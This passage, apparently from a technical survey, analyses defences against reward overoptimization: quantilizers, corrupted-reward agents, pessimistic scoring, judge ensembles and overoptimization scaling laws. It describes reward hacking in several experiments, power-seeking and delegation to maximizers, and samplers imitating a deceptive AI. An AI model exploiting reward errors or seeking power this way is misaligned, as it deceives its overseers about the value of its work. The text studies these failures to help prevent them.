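Quantilizing whole plans raises the score less than quantilizing each decision separately. Suppose the scores of 100 decisions are independent and normally distributed. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that handles each decision separately scores about 1.75 standard deviations above average on every one. If it samples from the best tenth of complete plans instead, its total score is only about 17.5 single-decision standard deviations above average, or 0.175 per decision. The cap applies to all 100 decisions together, so each can depart from the reference policy much less.

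That sacrifice brings no benefit if a single bad choice is enough to cause a disaster. The reference policy has a 0.1% chance of at least one such disaster in 1,000 choices, and multiplying this by 1,000 gives an upper limit of almost 100%, no better than before. More generally, if the total hidden cost is the sum of each decision's cost, quantilizing the decisions one by one multiplies the expected total by at most 1/q.

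Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) uses this kind of assumption to choose policies for systems that act over many steps. It treats the hidden harm as an unknown penalty in the reward at each step, and gives an algorithm that finds the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The two-bridge disaster fits this framework only if the description of each situation records whether the other bridge is already closed.

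### When the judge misses benefits as well as harms

A hidden cost can't be negative, so it can't represent a judge underrating a plan. Carey allows for underrating by writing true value as the judge's score plus a *hidden reward*, which is the judge's error with its sign reversed. Staff know only that the hidden reward averages at least −k over the reference policy's plans, and Carey asks which rule can then guarantee the highest true value.

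If no plan has a hidden reward above c, a quantilizer's average true value is at least

E[U] − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q,

where E[U] is its average score. With c = 0, this is Taylor's guarantee. The last term covers a situation where benefits and harms cancel out in the tests. Suppose the bridge closure hides a harm of 999 points and every other plan has an unscored benefit of one point. Under the reference policy the two balance exactly, because 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 999 = 0, so the judge seems right on average. At q = 0.1 the closure is ten times likelier while the other plans' benefits barely change, so the hidden reward falls to an average of −9 points. As long as the ceiling on hidden rewards is known, no rule has a better guarantee than a quantilizer with a suitable q.

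The result changes if hidden *harms* are limited and hidden benefits aren't. A city that could cheaply reverse any failed plan would be in this position. If no plan can be more than c points worse than its score, taking the highest-scoring plan guarantees that score minus c. Imitating the reference policy guarantees the policy's average score minus k. Carey proves that one of these two is always at least as good as any mixture, so quantilization has no advantage.

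If harms and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the reference policy has any guarantee. Any other policy makes some plan more likely and another less likely. If the first plan has an enormous hidden harm and the second an enormous hidden benefit, the two could cancel out under the reference policy but produce a huge net loss under the new one. Taylor had raised a related worry that quantilizers do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value, since a quantilizer may keep the harms and lose the benefits that offset them.

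The city can avoid part of this problem by measuring the judge's average *overrating* instead of its average error, counting every underrated plan as zero. Overrating is never negative, so the simple 1/q bound applies to it whatever benefits the judge misses. In the example with the 999-point harm, the average error is zero but the average overrating is about one point. Staff would see the danger, but only if their tests included a bridge closure. If the harm has no limit, no finite sample can establish the average.

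### Quantilizers in three games

Carey tested quantilization in three games, each with a proxy reward that differs from the true one. In *Mountain Car*, a car should reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. A learner trained on the proxy stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. In *Hopper*, a one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward, so the trained robot leaned over and fell. In *Video Pinball*, the proxy is the game's own score. The true reward also penalizes trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick the trained player used.

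The demonstrations were 901 human runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. For each quantilizer, Carey ranked these runs by the proxy, kept the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%, and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey also trained an imitator on all the runs.

In all three games, the quantilizers earned more true reward than the learners that maximized the proxy. They clearly outperformed the imitator only in Hopper at q = 0.01. Larger fractions brought no substantial improvement over the imitator in Hopper, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks is too strong if imitation counts as a baseline.

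The results don't follow the theory closely either. Video Pinball is the only one of the games where the hidden reward has a ceiling, and so the only one with a guarantee, but the clearest success came in Hopper. Carey points out that the networks learned from samples of play without access to the underlying distribution, and only approximated the quantilizers. In Video Pinball, a smaller q didn't consistently raise the proxy reward, and at q = 0.01 the network had only about four games to learn from. A city that trains a planner on its best proposals would also get only an approximate quantilizer, which can give some plans more than 1/q times their reference probability.

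### Randomness against corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) counts bad states instead of hidden costs. Its agent sees a false reward in some of the states it can reach. For example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The paper's quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold δ, and stays there. Taylor's rule instead fixes the fraction of plans, which determines the threshold.

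Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a fraction ε of the states is corrupt, and that good states are plentiful: at least half of all states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the states then passes the threshold, so at most ε/(1 − δ) of those that pass are corrupt. Even if corrupt states are worthless, the agent's expected true reward is at least

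δ × [1 − ε/(1 − δ)].

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √ε, which guarantees (1 − √ε)². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. Under the same assumptions, agents that maximize reward can lose nearly everything, because they may enter a corrupt state and stay there. Everitt and colleagues add that randomness would not help if corrupt states were scattered at random. It helps because the errors tend to be in the states a maximizer would choose.

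They tried this in a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the other tiles were worth 0.1. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. Softmax Q-learning adds some randomness by favoring high-valued actions without always taking the best one. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs:

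| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

According to the theory, δ should be 0.8 for this grid, but that threshold did worst of the three when there was one goal tile. Having only one good tile among 25 also violates the assumption that good states are plentiful. The quantilizing agents' results varied widely between runs, and many runs went badly, which the average doesn't show.

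Softmax did poorly partly because choosing randomly among actions differs from choosing randomly among outcomes. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where one action leads to an honest state and many others lead to the same corrupt one. An agent that sometimes acts at random will usually end up in the corrupt state, whereas one that chooses at random between the two states reaches the honest one half the time.

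The same difficulty affects quantilizers that sample whole policies. If a hundred policies lead to one corrupt state, the policies with the highest observed rewards may all exploit the same error. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the sampled policies to get their reward from different states, but their general algorithm takes far too much computation to run. Taylor's rule measures the top fraction by reference probability, not by number of policies, so a hundred wordings of the bridge closure still have a combined probability of only 0.1%. This helps only if the reference policy proposes the closure that rarely.

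### Is a quantilizer a small optimizer in disguise?

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, up to a constant, or about ten bits for q = 0.001. If the reference policy writes a numbered list of 1,024 drafts, an optimizer can name the best one with ten bits, and that draft will usually be among the top 0.1% or so of all plans. Conversely, if ten bits are enough to describe some plan, a reference distribution that favors short descriptions will propose it about once in 1,000 samples, up to a constant factor, and a quantilizer with a small enough q will find it. Researchers have long doubted that restricting an AI's output makes it safe, so the critics see no reason to trust a quantilizer.

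The danger of ten bits depends on what the possible messages refer to. If all 1,024 messages point to ordinary drafts about bus lanes or library hours, even a hostile optimizer can only pick the worst draft. If the messages are short computer programs that the city will run, ten bits chosen by a powerful optimizer might do great harm. Sampling from city planners' trusted plans resembles the first case. The constant also matters more than it seems to, because an extra 20 bits of output correspond to a q about a million times smaller, and so to a bound on harm about a million times weaker. Two systems that are equivalent in the critics' sense can therefore have very different guarantees.

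### Power-seeking and successors

Another worry is that a quantilizer might seek power, as a maximizer would. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that this tendency doesn't depend on perfect optimization. In its example, Pac-Man can go left and die or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. For each scoring of the three outcomes that puts death first, two rearrangements of the same scores put a fruit first. Most scorings therefore favor staying alive, which keeps more options open. The same holds for any *retargetable* decision-maker, which is roughly one where rearranging the scores can switch its choice from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one.

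A quantilizer can meet this condition if its reference policy gives every outcome the same probability. But suppose the reference policy proposes seizing control of the city's finances once in a million drafts. At q = 0.1, a quantilizer will propose this at most once in 100,000 drafts, however the scores are rearranged, so nobody can retarget it from ordinary proposals to the power grab. The protection is weaker for power-seeking that is more common in ordinary proposals. If 5% of those proposals ask for a larger budget and more authority for the planning department, the quantilizer may propose this half the time.

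A quantilizer might also hand its work to a maximizer. An agent that aims only for a good enough result has no reason to avoid building a maximizer, since it would reliably deliver that result. MIRI replies that maximizing may be a good way to reach a target without being a good way to quantilize. If handing decisions to a maximizer is very unlikely under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer will rarely do it, however well the maximizer would score.

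This reply again depends on the reference policy. Cities often hire outside firms, so 3% of the planner's ordinary drafts might propose buying an automated planning service. The quantilizer could then propose this 30% of the time, and if the service maximizes the judge's score, the cap no longer applies to the service's plans. The quantilization rule does not favor plans that keep later systems quantilizing, so staff would have to remove proposals to buy such a service from the reference policy or forbid them separately.

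### Where the trusted plans come from

All these replies assume a trustworthy source of ordinary plans. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers using a language model as that source, prompted with a description of a good person who wants to accomplish the task. The model may well write what such a person would do, but it may also write as someone who merely thinks they are good. Describing the person as extremely capable makes the plans more useful, but it also makes any mistakes more serious.

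Jermyn argues that quantilizing makes this worse as q shrinks. With a small q, the chosen plan might come from the model imitating a biologist more brilliant than any alive, or imitating a deceptive AI that is pretending to be one. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. At q = 0.001, staff also need roughly 1,000 drafts for each selection, and Jermyn suspects that the computation would be better used to train a larger model for longer.

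A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than strong optimizers, not safer than the model they sample from. On this view, the loss of safety from filtering matters less than whether the original distribution was safe. The commenter also suggested training a second model on the filtered plans, so that generating each plan takes less computation. As in Carey's experiments, though, the second model would only approximate the quantilizer and could exceed the cap.

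The commenter's point about the original distribution seems right for the city. Cohen and colleagues' objection to learned references also applies. If the imitation sometimes produces plans that real planners never would, the quantilizer caps the probability of those plans at a multiple of the imitation's mistaken probability.

### Running a quantilizer with a language model

LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but the sampling step is easy with a language model. To approximate q = 0.1, staff can have the reference policy write 1,000 drafts, then pick at random from the 100 that score highest. The cap still holds exactly with a finite sample. A plan with probability p appears 1,000p times on average, and each appearance has at most a one-in-100 chance of selection, so the plan's total chance is at most 10p. In the three-plan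 city, this procedure would propose the timetable about 95% of the time, slightly less than the ideal 99%, and the bridge closure 1% of the time. Best-of-ten sampling has the same cap, so it works as a crude quantilizer.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies close relatives of quantilization and how true reward changes as selection gets stronger. True reward may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The paper introduces *Best-of-Poisson* sampling, an alternative to best-of-n that approximates the exponential solution of the KL-penalized objective. That solution depends on the size of the scores as well as their ranking, whereas a quantilizer uses only the ranking. The paper also introduces ways to hedge between the proxy reward and the reference distribution.

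*Soft best-of-n* is closer to Taylor's rule. It writes n drafts and picks randomly among several high scorers instead of always taking the top one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots from images and instructions, with 75 candidate actions at a time. As the number of candidates grew, ordinary best-of-n increasingly picked actions whose predicted scores were too optimistic. The softer rule keeps a single overestimated score from deciding the choice, but it still favors the highest scorers, whereas a quantilizer is equally likely to pick any draft above its cutoff.

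## Scoring unfamiliar plans pessimistically

Quantilizers and distance penalties take the judge's score as given and limit what the search can do with it. *Pessimism* changes the score itself. It gives each plan a low estimate of its value, and lowers that estimate further when staff have little evidence about similar plans. Much of the theory comes from *offline reinforcement learning*, where a system learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions and their results, with no new trials. Steier gives the example of a treatment policy learned from hospital records, which nobody should use without good evidence that it improves on current practice.

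A system that can experiment corrects an overestimate by trying the overrated treatment, getting a poor result and lowering the estimate. An offline system never gets that result, so the overestimate stays, and a search for the best action tends to choose the overrated treatment. The city is in the same position because its record is the panel's 3,000 ratings, and no new rating corrects the judge's score for an unfamiliar plan during the search.

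### The lower-confidence-bound rule

The basic rule replaces the judge's score U with a lower bound,

L(plan) = U(plan) − λ × s(plan),

where s is the uncertainty of the score and λ sets the degree of pessimism. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, gives this as a general form of the approach.

Suppose a better bus timetable scores 8 with an uncertainty of 1, and free minibuses score 10 with an uncertainty of 4. At λ = 1 the lower bounds are 7 and 6, so the city chooses the timetable. The minibuses would win if λ were below 2/3. They may still be the better plan, since their true value could be anywhere from 6 to 14.

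In the simplest case, the uncertainty depends on how many similar plans the panel has rated. If ratings of similar plans typically vary by 8 points, the average of n ratings has a standard error of 8/√n. That is 1 point for 64 timetables and 4 points for four minibus schemes. If the panel rated 60 more minibus schemes and the average stayed at 10, the standard error would fall to 1 point and the minibuses would outscore the timetables by 9 to 7.

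### Why a few well-covered plans are enough

Suppose every score is within s of the true value V, and the city picks the plan a with the highest lower bound at λ = 1. For any other plan p,

V(a) ≥ L(a) ≥ L(p) = U(p) − s(p) ≥ V(p) − 2s(p).

The chosen plan is therefore worse than p by at most twice the uncertainty about p. If the city took the plan with the highest score instead, the same steps would bound the loss by s(p) + s(a). This guarantee is much weaker because the search could choose a plan with a very large s(a).

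If plan p makes up a fraction 1/C of N rated plans, it has N/C ratings. With a typical variation of σ points, the loss compared with p is at most 2σ√(C/N), where C is the coverage coefficient of a policy that always proposes p. With σ = 8 and N = 3,000, this limit is about 0.9 points for a plan that makes up a tenth of the ratings and 16 points for one that appears once. The city can expect to do nearly as well as the best plan its data cover well, but has no useful guarantee about the rest. Halving the limit takes four times as many ratings, and Steier reports the same relation for pessimistic learning over many steps.

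The proof holds only if all the bounds are correct at once. If errors follow a bell curve, a margin of two standard errors leaves about 2.3% of plans, or 23,000 in a million, with lower bounds that are too high, and a search for high bounds will favor those plans. A margin of five standard errors would leave fewer than one such plan in a million on average, but it would also rule out many more good plans.

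### Conservative Q-learning

A system that makes many decisions in a row often learns *Q-values*, which estimate the total reward from taking an action now and following the policy afterwards. Standard Q-learning updates each estimate by adding the immediate reward to the highest Q-value available in the next situation. If the system overrates an action that nobody in the record took, the error spreads back to every earlier decision that could lead to that action.

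*Conservative Q-learning*, a method from 2020, lowers the Q-values of actions that the data don't support. A version with a single decision shows how. Let y be the ordinary estimate, π₀ the policy that produced the record and π the new policy. Training minimizes

½ Σ π₀(a) × [Q(a) − y(a)]² + α × Σ [π(a) − π₀(a)] × Q(a).

The first sum keeps Q close to the ordinary estimate. The second makes it costly to give high values to actions that the new policy takes more often than the old one did. Setting the derivative to zero gives

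Q(a) = y(a) − α × [π(a)/π₀(a) − 1].

In the two-plan city, where optimization raised the car ban from 10% of proposals to 50%, α = 2 lowers the car ban's value by 8 points and raises the bus lane's by 0.9. Averaged over the new policy's proposals, the reduction is α times the chi-squared divergence, so this form of pessimism is closely related to the chi-squared penalty. It uses rarity in place of measured uncertainty, so with the same α, the car ban loses 8 points whether the record contains three car bans or three hundred. The designer therefore has to reduce α as data accumulate.

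### Scoring with several judges

A city with several judges can use the spread of their scores as the measure of uncertainty. Suppose five judges score the timetable 6.5, 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 9.5, and the minibuses 4, 8, 10, 12 and 16. The means are 8 and 10 and the standard deviations are 1 and 4, as in the earlier example.

| Rule | Better timetable | Free minibuses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 10 |
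| Mean minus standard deviation | 7 | 6 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 7.5 | 2 |
| Minimum | 6.5 | 4 |

Only the plain mean favors the minibuses. The minimum is the simplest to justify, because it overrates a plan only if every judge does.

These rules compare scores from different judges, so the scores need a common zero. Judges trained on pairs of answers learn only the difference in score between two answers to the same request, and each judge may add its own constant. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore trained their judges with an extra term that pulls each pair's scores towards zero.

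*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of such ensembles for fine-tuning language models. It used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for the truth and trained five much smaller ones, mostly with 44 million parameters, on its preferences. Some runs reversed a quarter of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human raters. The study then picked the best of up to 12,500 answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Scoring answers by the ensemble's minimum, or by its mean minus half its variance, led to no overoptimization, while scoring them by the plain mean did when the preferences were noisy. Ensembles performed about 30% better than the average single reward model with clean preferences and about 75% better with noisy ones.

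When Coste and colleagues trained the language model against the ensemble, pessimism reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the KL penalty needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, and performance fell significantly.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), Barla, Nevali and colleagues apply the minimum to policies instead of scores. They train several policies on separate parts of the preference data and base each answer's probability on the lowest that any policy assigns it. Their method resembles the pessimistic imitator, but it rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 instead of asking a human. It generates answers from one policy and rejects some, so it takes longer when the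 policies disagree. For finite sets of prompts and answers, they prove a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the policy used for comparison. Unlike the chi-squared method of Huang and colleagues, theirs doesn't require knowing which policy produced the data. They report better results than standard direct preference optimization on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

### Giving each plan a distribution of scores

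A *distributional reward model* outputs a range of possible scores with probabilities. Hahami and colleagues show that the ensemble rules are special cases of one formula for such a model. Imagine an adversary who can make low scores more probable but pays β times the KL divergence from the model's own distribution. The resulting score is

−β × ln E[exp(−r/β)],

where r is the uncertain score. With a very large β the adversary can't afford to change anything, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero it gives the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², it gives exactly μ − σ²/(2β).

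At β = 1, the exact formula gives the timetable 7.5 and the minibuses 5.6. The bell-curve shortcut gives the timetable the same score but the minibuses only 2, which is below every judge's score. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the judges could produce a score that low. They still recommend the shortcut for small ensembles, because a few scores provide little information about a distribution beyond its mean and variance.

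Their derivation also shows that treating the score as Bayesian evidence, as Korbak and colleagues do, doesn't automatically lead to pessimism. If the designer averages exp(r/β) over the uncertain score, uncertainty *raises* a plan's score. The minibuses would get 14.4, because the one judge who gave them 16 dominates the average. The designer needs a separate reason for pessimism, such as the search's tendency to find overrated plans.

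The formula's accuracy depends on the distribution it uses. Reward models usually learn from labels that record only which answer won, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference get the same label. Hahami and colleagues suggest training on raters' degrees of confidence instead. Their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test whether this prevents overoptimization.

### Planning for any plausible reward

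Robust optimization judges a policy by its worst case over all reward functions within some distance of the learned one. The standard version maximizes the policy's lowest value across those functions. Wang and colleagues instead minimize the largest amount by which its value falls short of the best policy's under the same reward function.

For example, suppose two plans score 10 and 8, and the scores may be wrong by a total of 4 points. In the worst case for value, the plan the city proposes more often loses all 4 points. The city gets the highest guaranteed average, 7, by proposing each plan half the time. Always proposing the first plan guarantees only 6. If the city instead wants to minimize its largest possible shortfall from the better plan, it proposes the first plan 75% of the time. That shortfall is then at most 1.5 points, compared with 3 for an even split and 2 for always proposing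 the first plan.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the judge ranks plans correctly, minimizing the worst shortfall yields at least as much true value as maximizing the worst value. But the judge's ranking of an unfamiliar plan may be wrong, and relying more on that ranking could do more harm. Both methods also apply the same error budget to well-studied and unfamiliar plans, so neither is pessimistic specifically about unfamiliar ones.

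Their experiments are less favorable to pessimism than those of Coste and colleagues. They trained a model with half a billion parameters against a reward model that agreed with a larger, held-out one on 85.7% of comparisons. The highest score each method reached on the held-out model, averaged over five runs, was:

| Method | Peak held-out score |
|---|---|
| Worst-case shortfall | 1.43 |
| Standard training (GRPO) | 1.27 |
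| Standard training (PPO) | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, mean minus disagreement | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, plain mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Ensembles and the worst-case-value method both reached lower peak scores than training with no such protection. But a peak score doesn't reflect any later decline, which pessimism is supposed to prevent. A city without access to the true values couldn't reliably stop at the peak.

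### How this differs from a distance penalty

Pessimism lets the planner move far from the reference policy only where the evidence is good. Suppose the panel has rated 400 citywide networks of bus lanes but only four plans for a new kind of parking permit. Pessimism would penalize the permit plans more, even though the reference policy proposes them much more often than it proposes bus-lane networks, which are rare in its drafts.

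| Plan | Density ratio | Rated examples | KL charge at β = 2 | Uncertainty charge at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus-lane network | 5,000 | 400 | 17.0 points | 0.4 points |
| Parking permit | 2 | 4 | 1.4 points | 4.0 points |

The KL penalty would probably block the bus-lane network, even though staff have ample evidence about it, and would barely penalize the parking permit, which they know little about.

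Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, similarly object that distance limits also block good answers that are only slightly unusual. They instead train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. Its prediction error is larger on unusual answers, so they subtract it from the reward model's score. They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter model that wrote up to 512 answers to each question. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from two other test sets containing harder mathematics and varied reasoning questions. The small network learned only from GSM8K answers.

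| Accuracy with 512 answers | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K fell from a peak of 79.3% as the number of answers grew. The penalty nearly eliminated that decline. The last row shows the results of picking the answer with the most predictable features, without using the reward model. This method came within a point of the combined method on GSM8K and beat it on the other two sets, so much of the benefit seems to come from choosing typical answers. That is sensible when typical answers tend to be correct, but a city looking for an unusually good plan would gain less from it.

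Unlike a distance penalty, pessimistic scoring depends on estimating where the judge is likely to be wrong. It fails if the estimated uncertainty for a bad plan is too low.

### Errors that all the judges share

If five judges all give the bridge closure 10 points, their disagreement is zero and every rule in the ensemble table gives it 10. The judges would give the same scores if the closure were worth 10 and they were right, or if it were worth −40 and they all overrated it by 50. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. Staff need outside evidence, such as the panel's rating of that plan.

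Shared errors also make an ensemble worth less than its size suggests. If J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging their scores reduces error only as much as

J / [1 + (J − 1) × ρ]

independent judges would. As J grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.36 even a thousand judges are worth fewer than three.

| Source | Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
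|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine language models were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data for online shops, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Mixing families helps, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate shared errors.

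These figures come from ordinary test items, whereas a search selects for plans that all the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab calculate the size of this effect when errors are light-tailed. If each judge's error is typically 4 points and the city picks the best of 100 drafts, the average overrating of the chosen draft is at most about 4 points with nine independent judges. If the nine judges are equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones, the limit is about 8 points.

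Eisenstein and colleagues showed that some of the errors reward models share come from pretraining. They pretrained five versions of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times on the same preferences. This produced 25 reward models with nearly identical accuracy on familiar answers. But when one of them picked the best of several answers, reward models from the same pretraining run also overrated its choice, while those from other runs scored it much lower. Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs therefore worked better than ensembles drawn from a single run. Their members still shared weaknesses, and language models trained against them wrote summaries that were too short or too wordy, depending on the task.

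*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on GSM8K against several evaluators at once. Accuracy rose at first and then fell while the evaluators' combined reward kept climbing. The model had found faulty patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed.

Combining judges' scores in cleverer ways than averaging may not help much. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules, including the minimum and an uncertainty penalty, on 120 GSM8K problems with five judges and 32 answers per problem. None picked correct answers clearly more often than the plain mean, though five judges did modestly better than one. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could have missed real differences. They also devised a statistical certificate for bounding shared errors, but it gave no useful bound with 80 pairs of answers, and they estimate it would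 need about 100,000.

### Does conservative training make reward hacking worse later?

*Pessimism's Paradox* claims that training a model conservatively on a fixed dataset makes it more prone to exploit a reward model when training continues with new answers. The researchers used direct preference optimization to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a general preference dataset. They set β, the strength of the pull towards the reference policy, at 0.310, 1.000 or 2.379. They then trained each version on GSM8K problems, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward.

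Reward hacking was measured as the amount by which the average reward exceeded the true accuracy, each divided by its starting value, added up over training.

| β in the first stage | Accumulated reward hacking | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

A strong pull makes the answers less varied. The researchers argue that this leaves further training with fewer ways to find real improvements, so it exploits the reward models' errors instead.

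The evidence for this is weak. The paper reports a perfect rank correlation across three settings with p < 0.05, but three values in random order have a one-in-six chance of being in perfect order, so the p-value can't be that low. It reports no repeated runs, although it recommends at least three. The entropy of the first-stage models' answers, a measure of their variety, was almost the same at all three settings, at about 0.81 to 0.82. The most conservative model's entropy rose slightly in the second stage. Entropy should fall as β rises, according to the paper's theory, but the proof in its appendix derives the opposite.

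The measure of reward hacking is also doubtful. For most of the training the gap was negative, meaning that accuracy had risen more than reward relative to their starting values. At the lowest β the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the starting accuracy was zero and the researchers divided by a tiny number. Because the total counts only positive gaps, this division could make the least conservative model look safest.

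The researchers acknowledge that they tested only three settings and one family of models. They still recommend keeping β below about 1.08, based on a three-parameter curve fitted to three points. The second stage also had a distance penalty that grew with β, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the first stage.

Even if this result were reliable, it wouldn't be evidence against lower-confidence-bound scoring. The "pessimism" in the title refers to a pull towards the reference policy, and the second stage rewarded the average of the three reward models without subtracting anything for disagreement between them. A fairer test would keep subtracting a penalty for disagreement throughout the second stage, when the model is writing answers that aren't in the original record.

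## Setting the limit and noticing when a plan has crossed it

Each method has a number that controls how strict it is: β for a distance penalty, n for best-of-n sampling, q for a quantilizer and λ for pessimistic scoring. If the setting is too loose, the planner exploits the judge's errors, and if it is too strict, the city gets little more than the plans it already had. The right setting depends on how fast the judge becomes unreliable as the planner moves away from the reference policy. To measure that, staff need to compare the judge with something more trustworthy.

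### Where true value peaks

Human ratings are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

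Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, whose average gold score counts as zero. The gold score followed one curve for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constant a describes the early gains, and b describes how quickly overoptimization erodes them. To find the peak, set the derivative to zero. For best-of-n this gives a − 2bd = 0, so d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning it gives a − b ln d − b = 0, so d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 6 and b = 2:

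| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 2.25 nats (about 25 drafts) | 55 nats |
| Gold score at the peak | 4.5 | 14.8 |
| KL divergence where the whole gain is lost | 9 nats (about 22,000 drafts) | 403 nats |

The columns show why a limit measured for one method is useless for the other. They don't show which method is better, because a and b differ between methods in practice. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and advise against using KL divergence to compare the two.

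The peak's location is also sensitive to b. If b were 2.4 instead of 2, the peak for reinforcement learning would be at 20 nats. A city that still stopped at 55 nats would get 8.9 points instead of the best possible 10.8. Because the curve is fairly flat near the top, a moderate mistake lowers the score only slightly, if the formula still holds there.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they tolerated more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

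Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What later experiments changed

The curve for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) treated GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth and found that the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic. Longer answers are often preferred even when they aren't better, but correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

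Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the limit should depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true values of all possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. After M comparisons, a policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most

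σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given request. They conclude that K should be about ln(pM). If p is 0.01, then 30,000 comparisons support a budget of about 5.7 nats and 300,000 support about 8.0. Ten times as much data therefore adds only 2.3 nats.

Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of ln M, as predicted, although for the smallest proxy ln M itself fitted almost as well. They left human preferences and trained policies to future work. The model is also too optimistic for the city, because in it a plan that nobody has compared with another is, on average, exactly as good as an ordinary one. A planner that strays outside the data would therefore waste its effort but wouldn't tend towards disasters.

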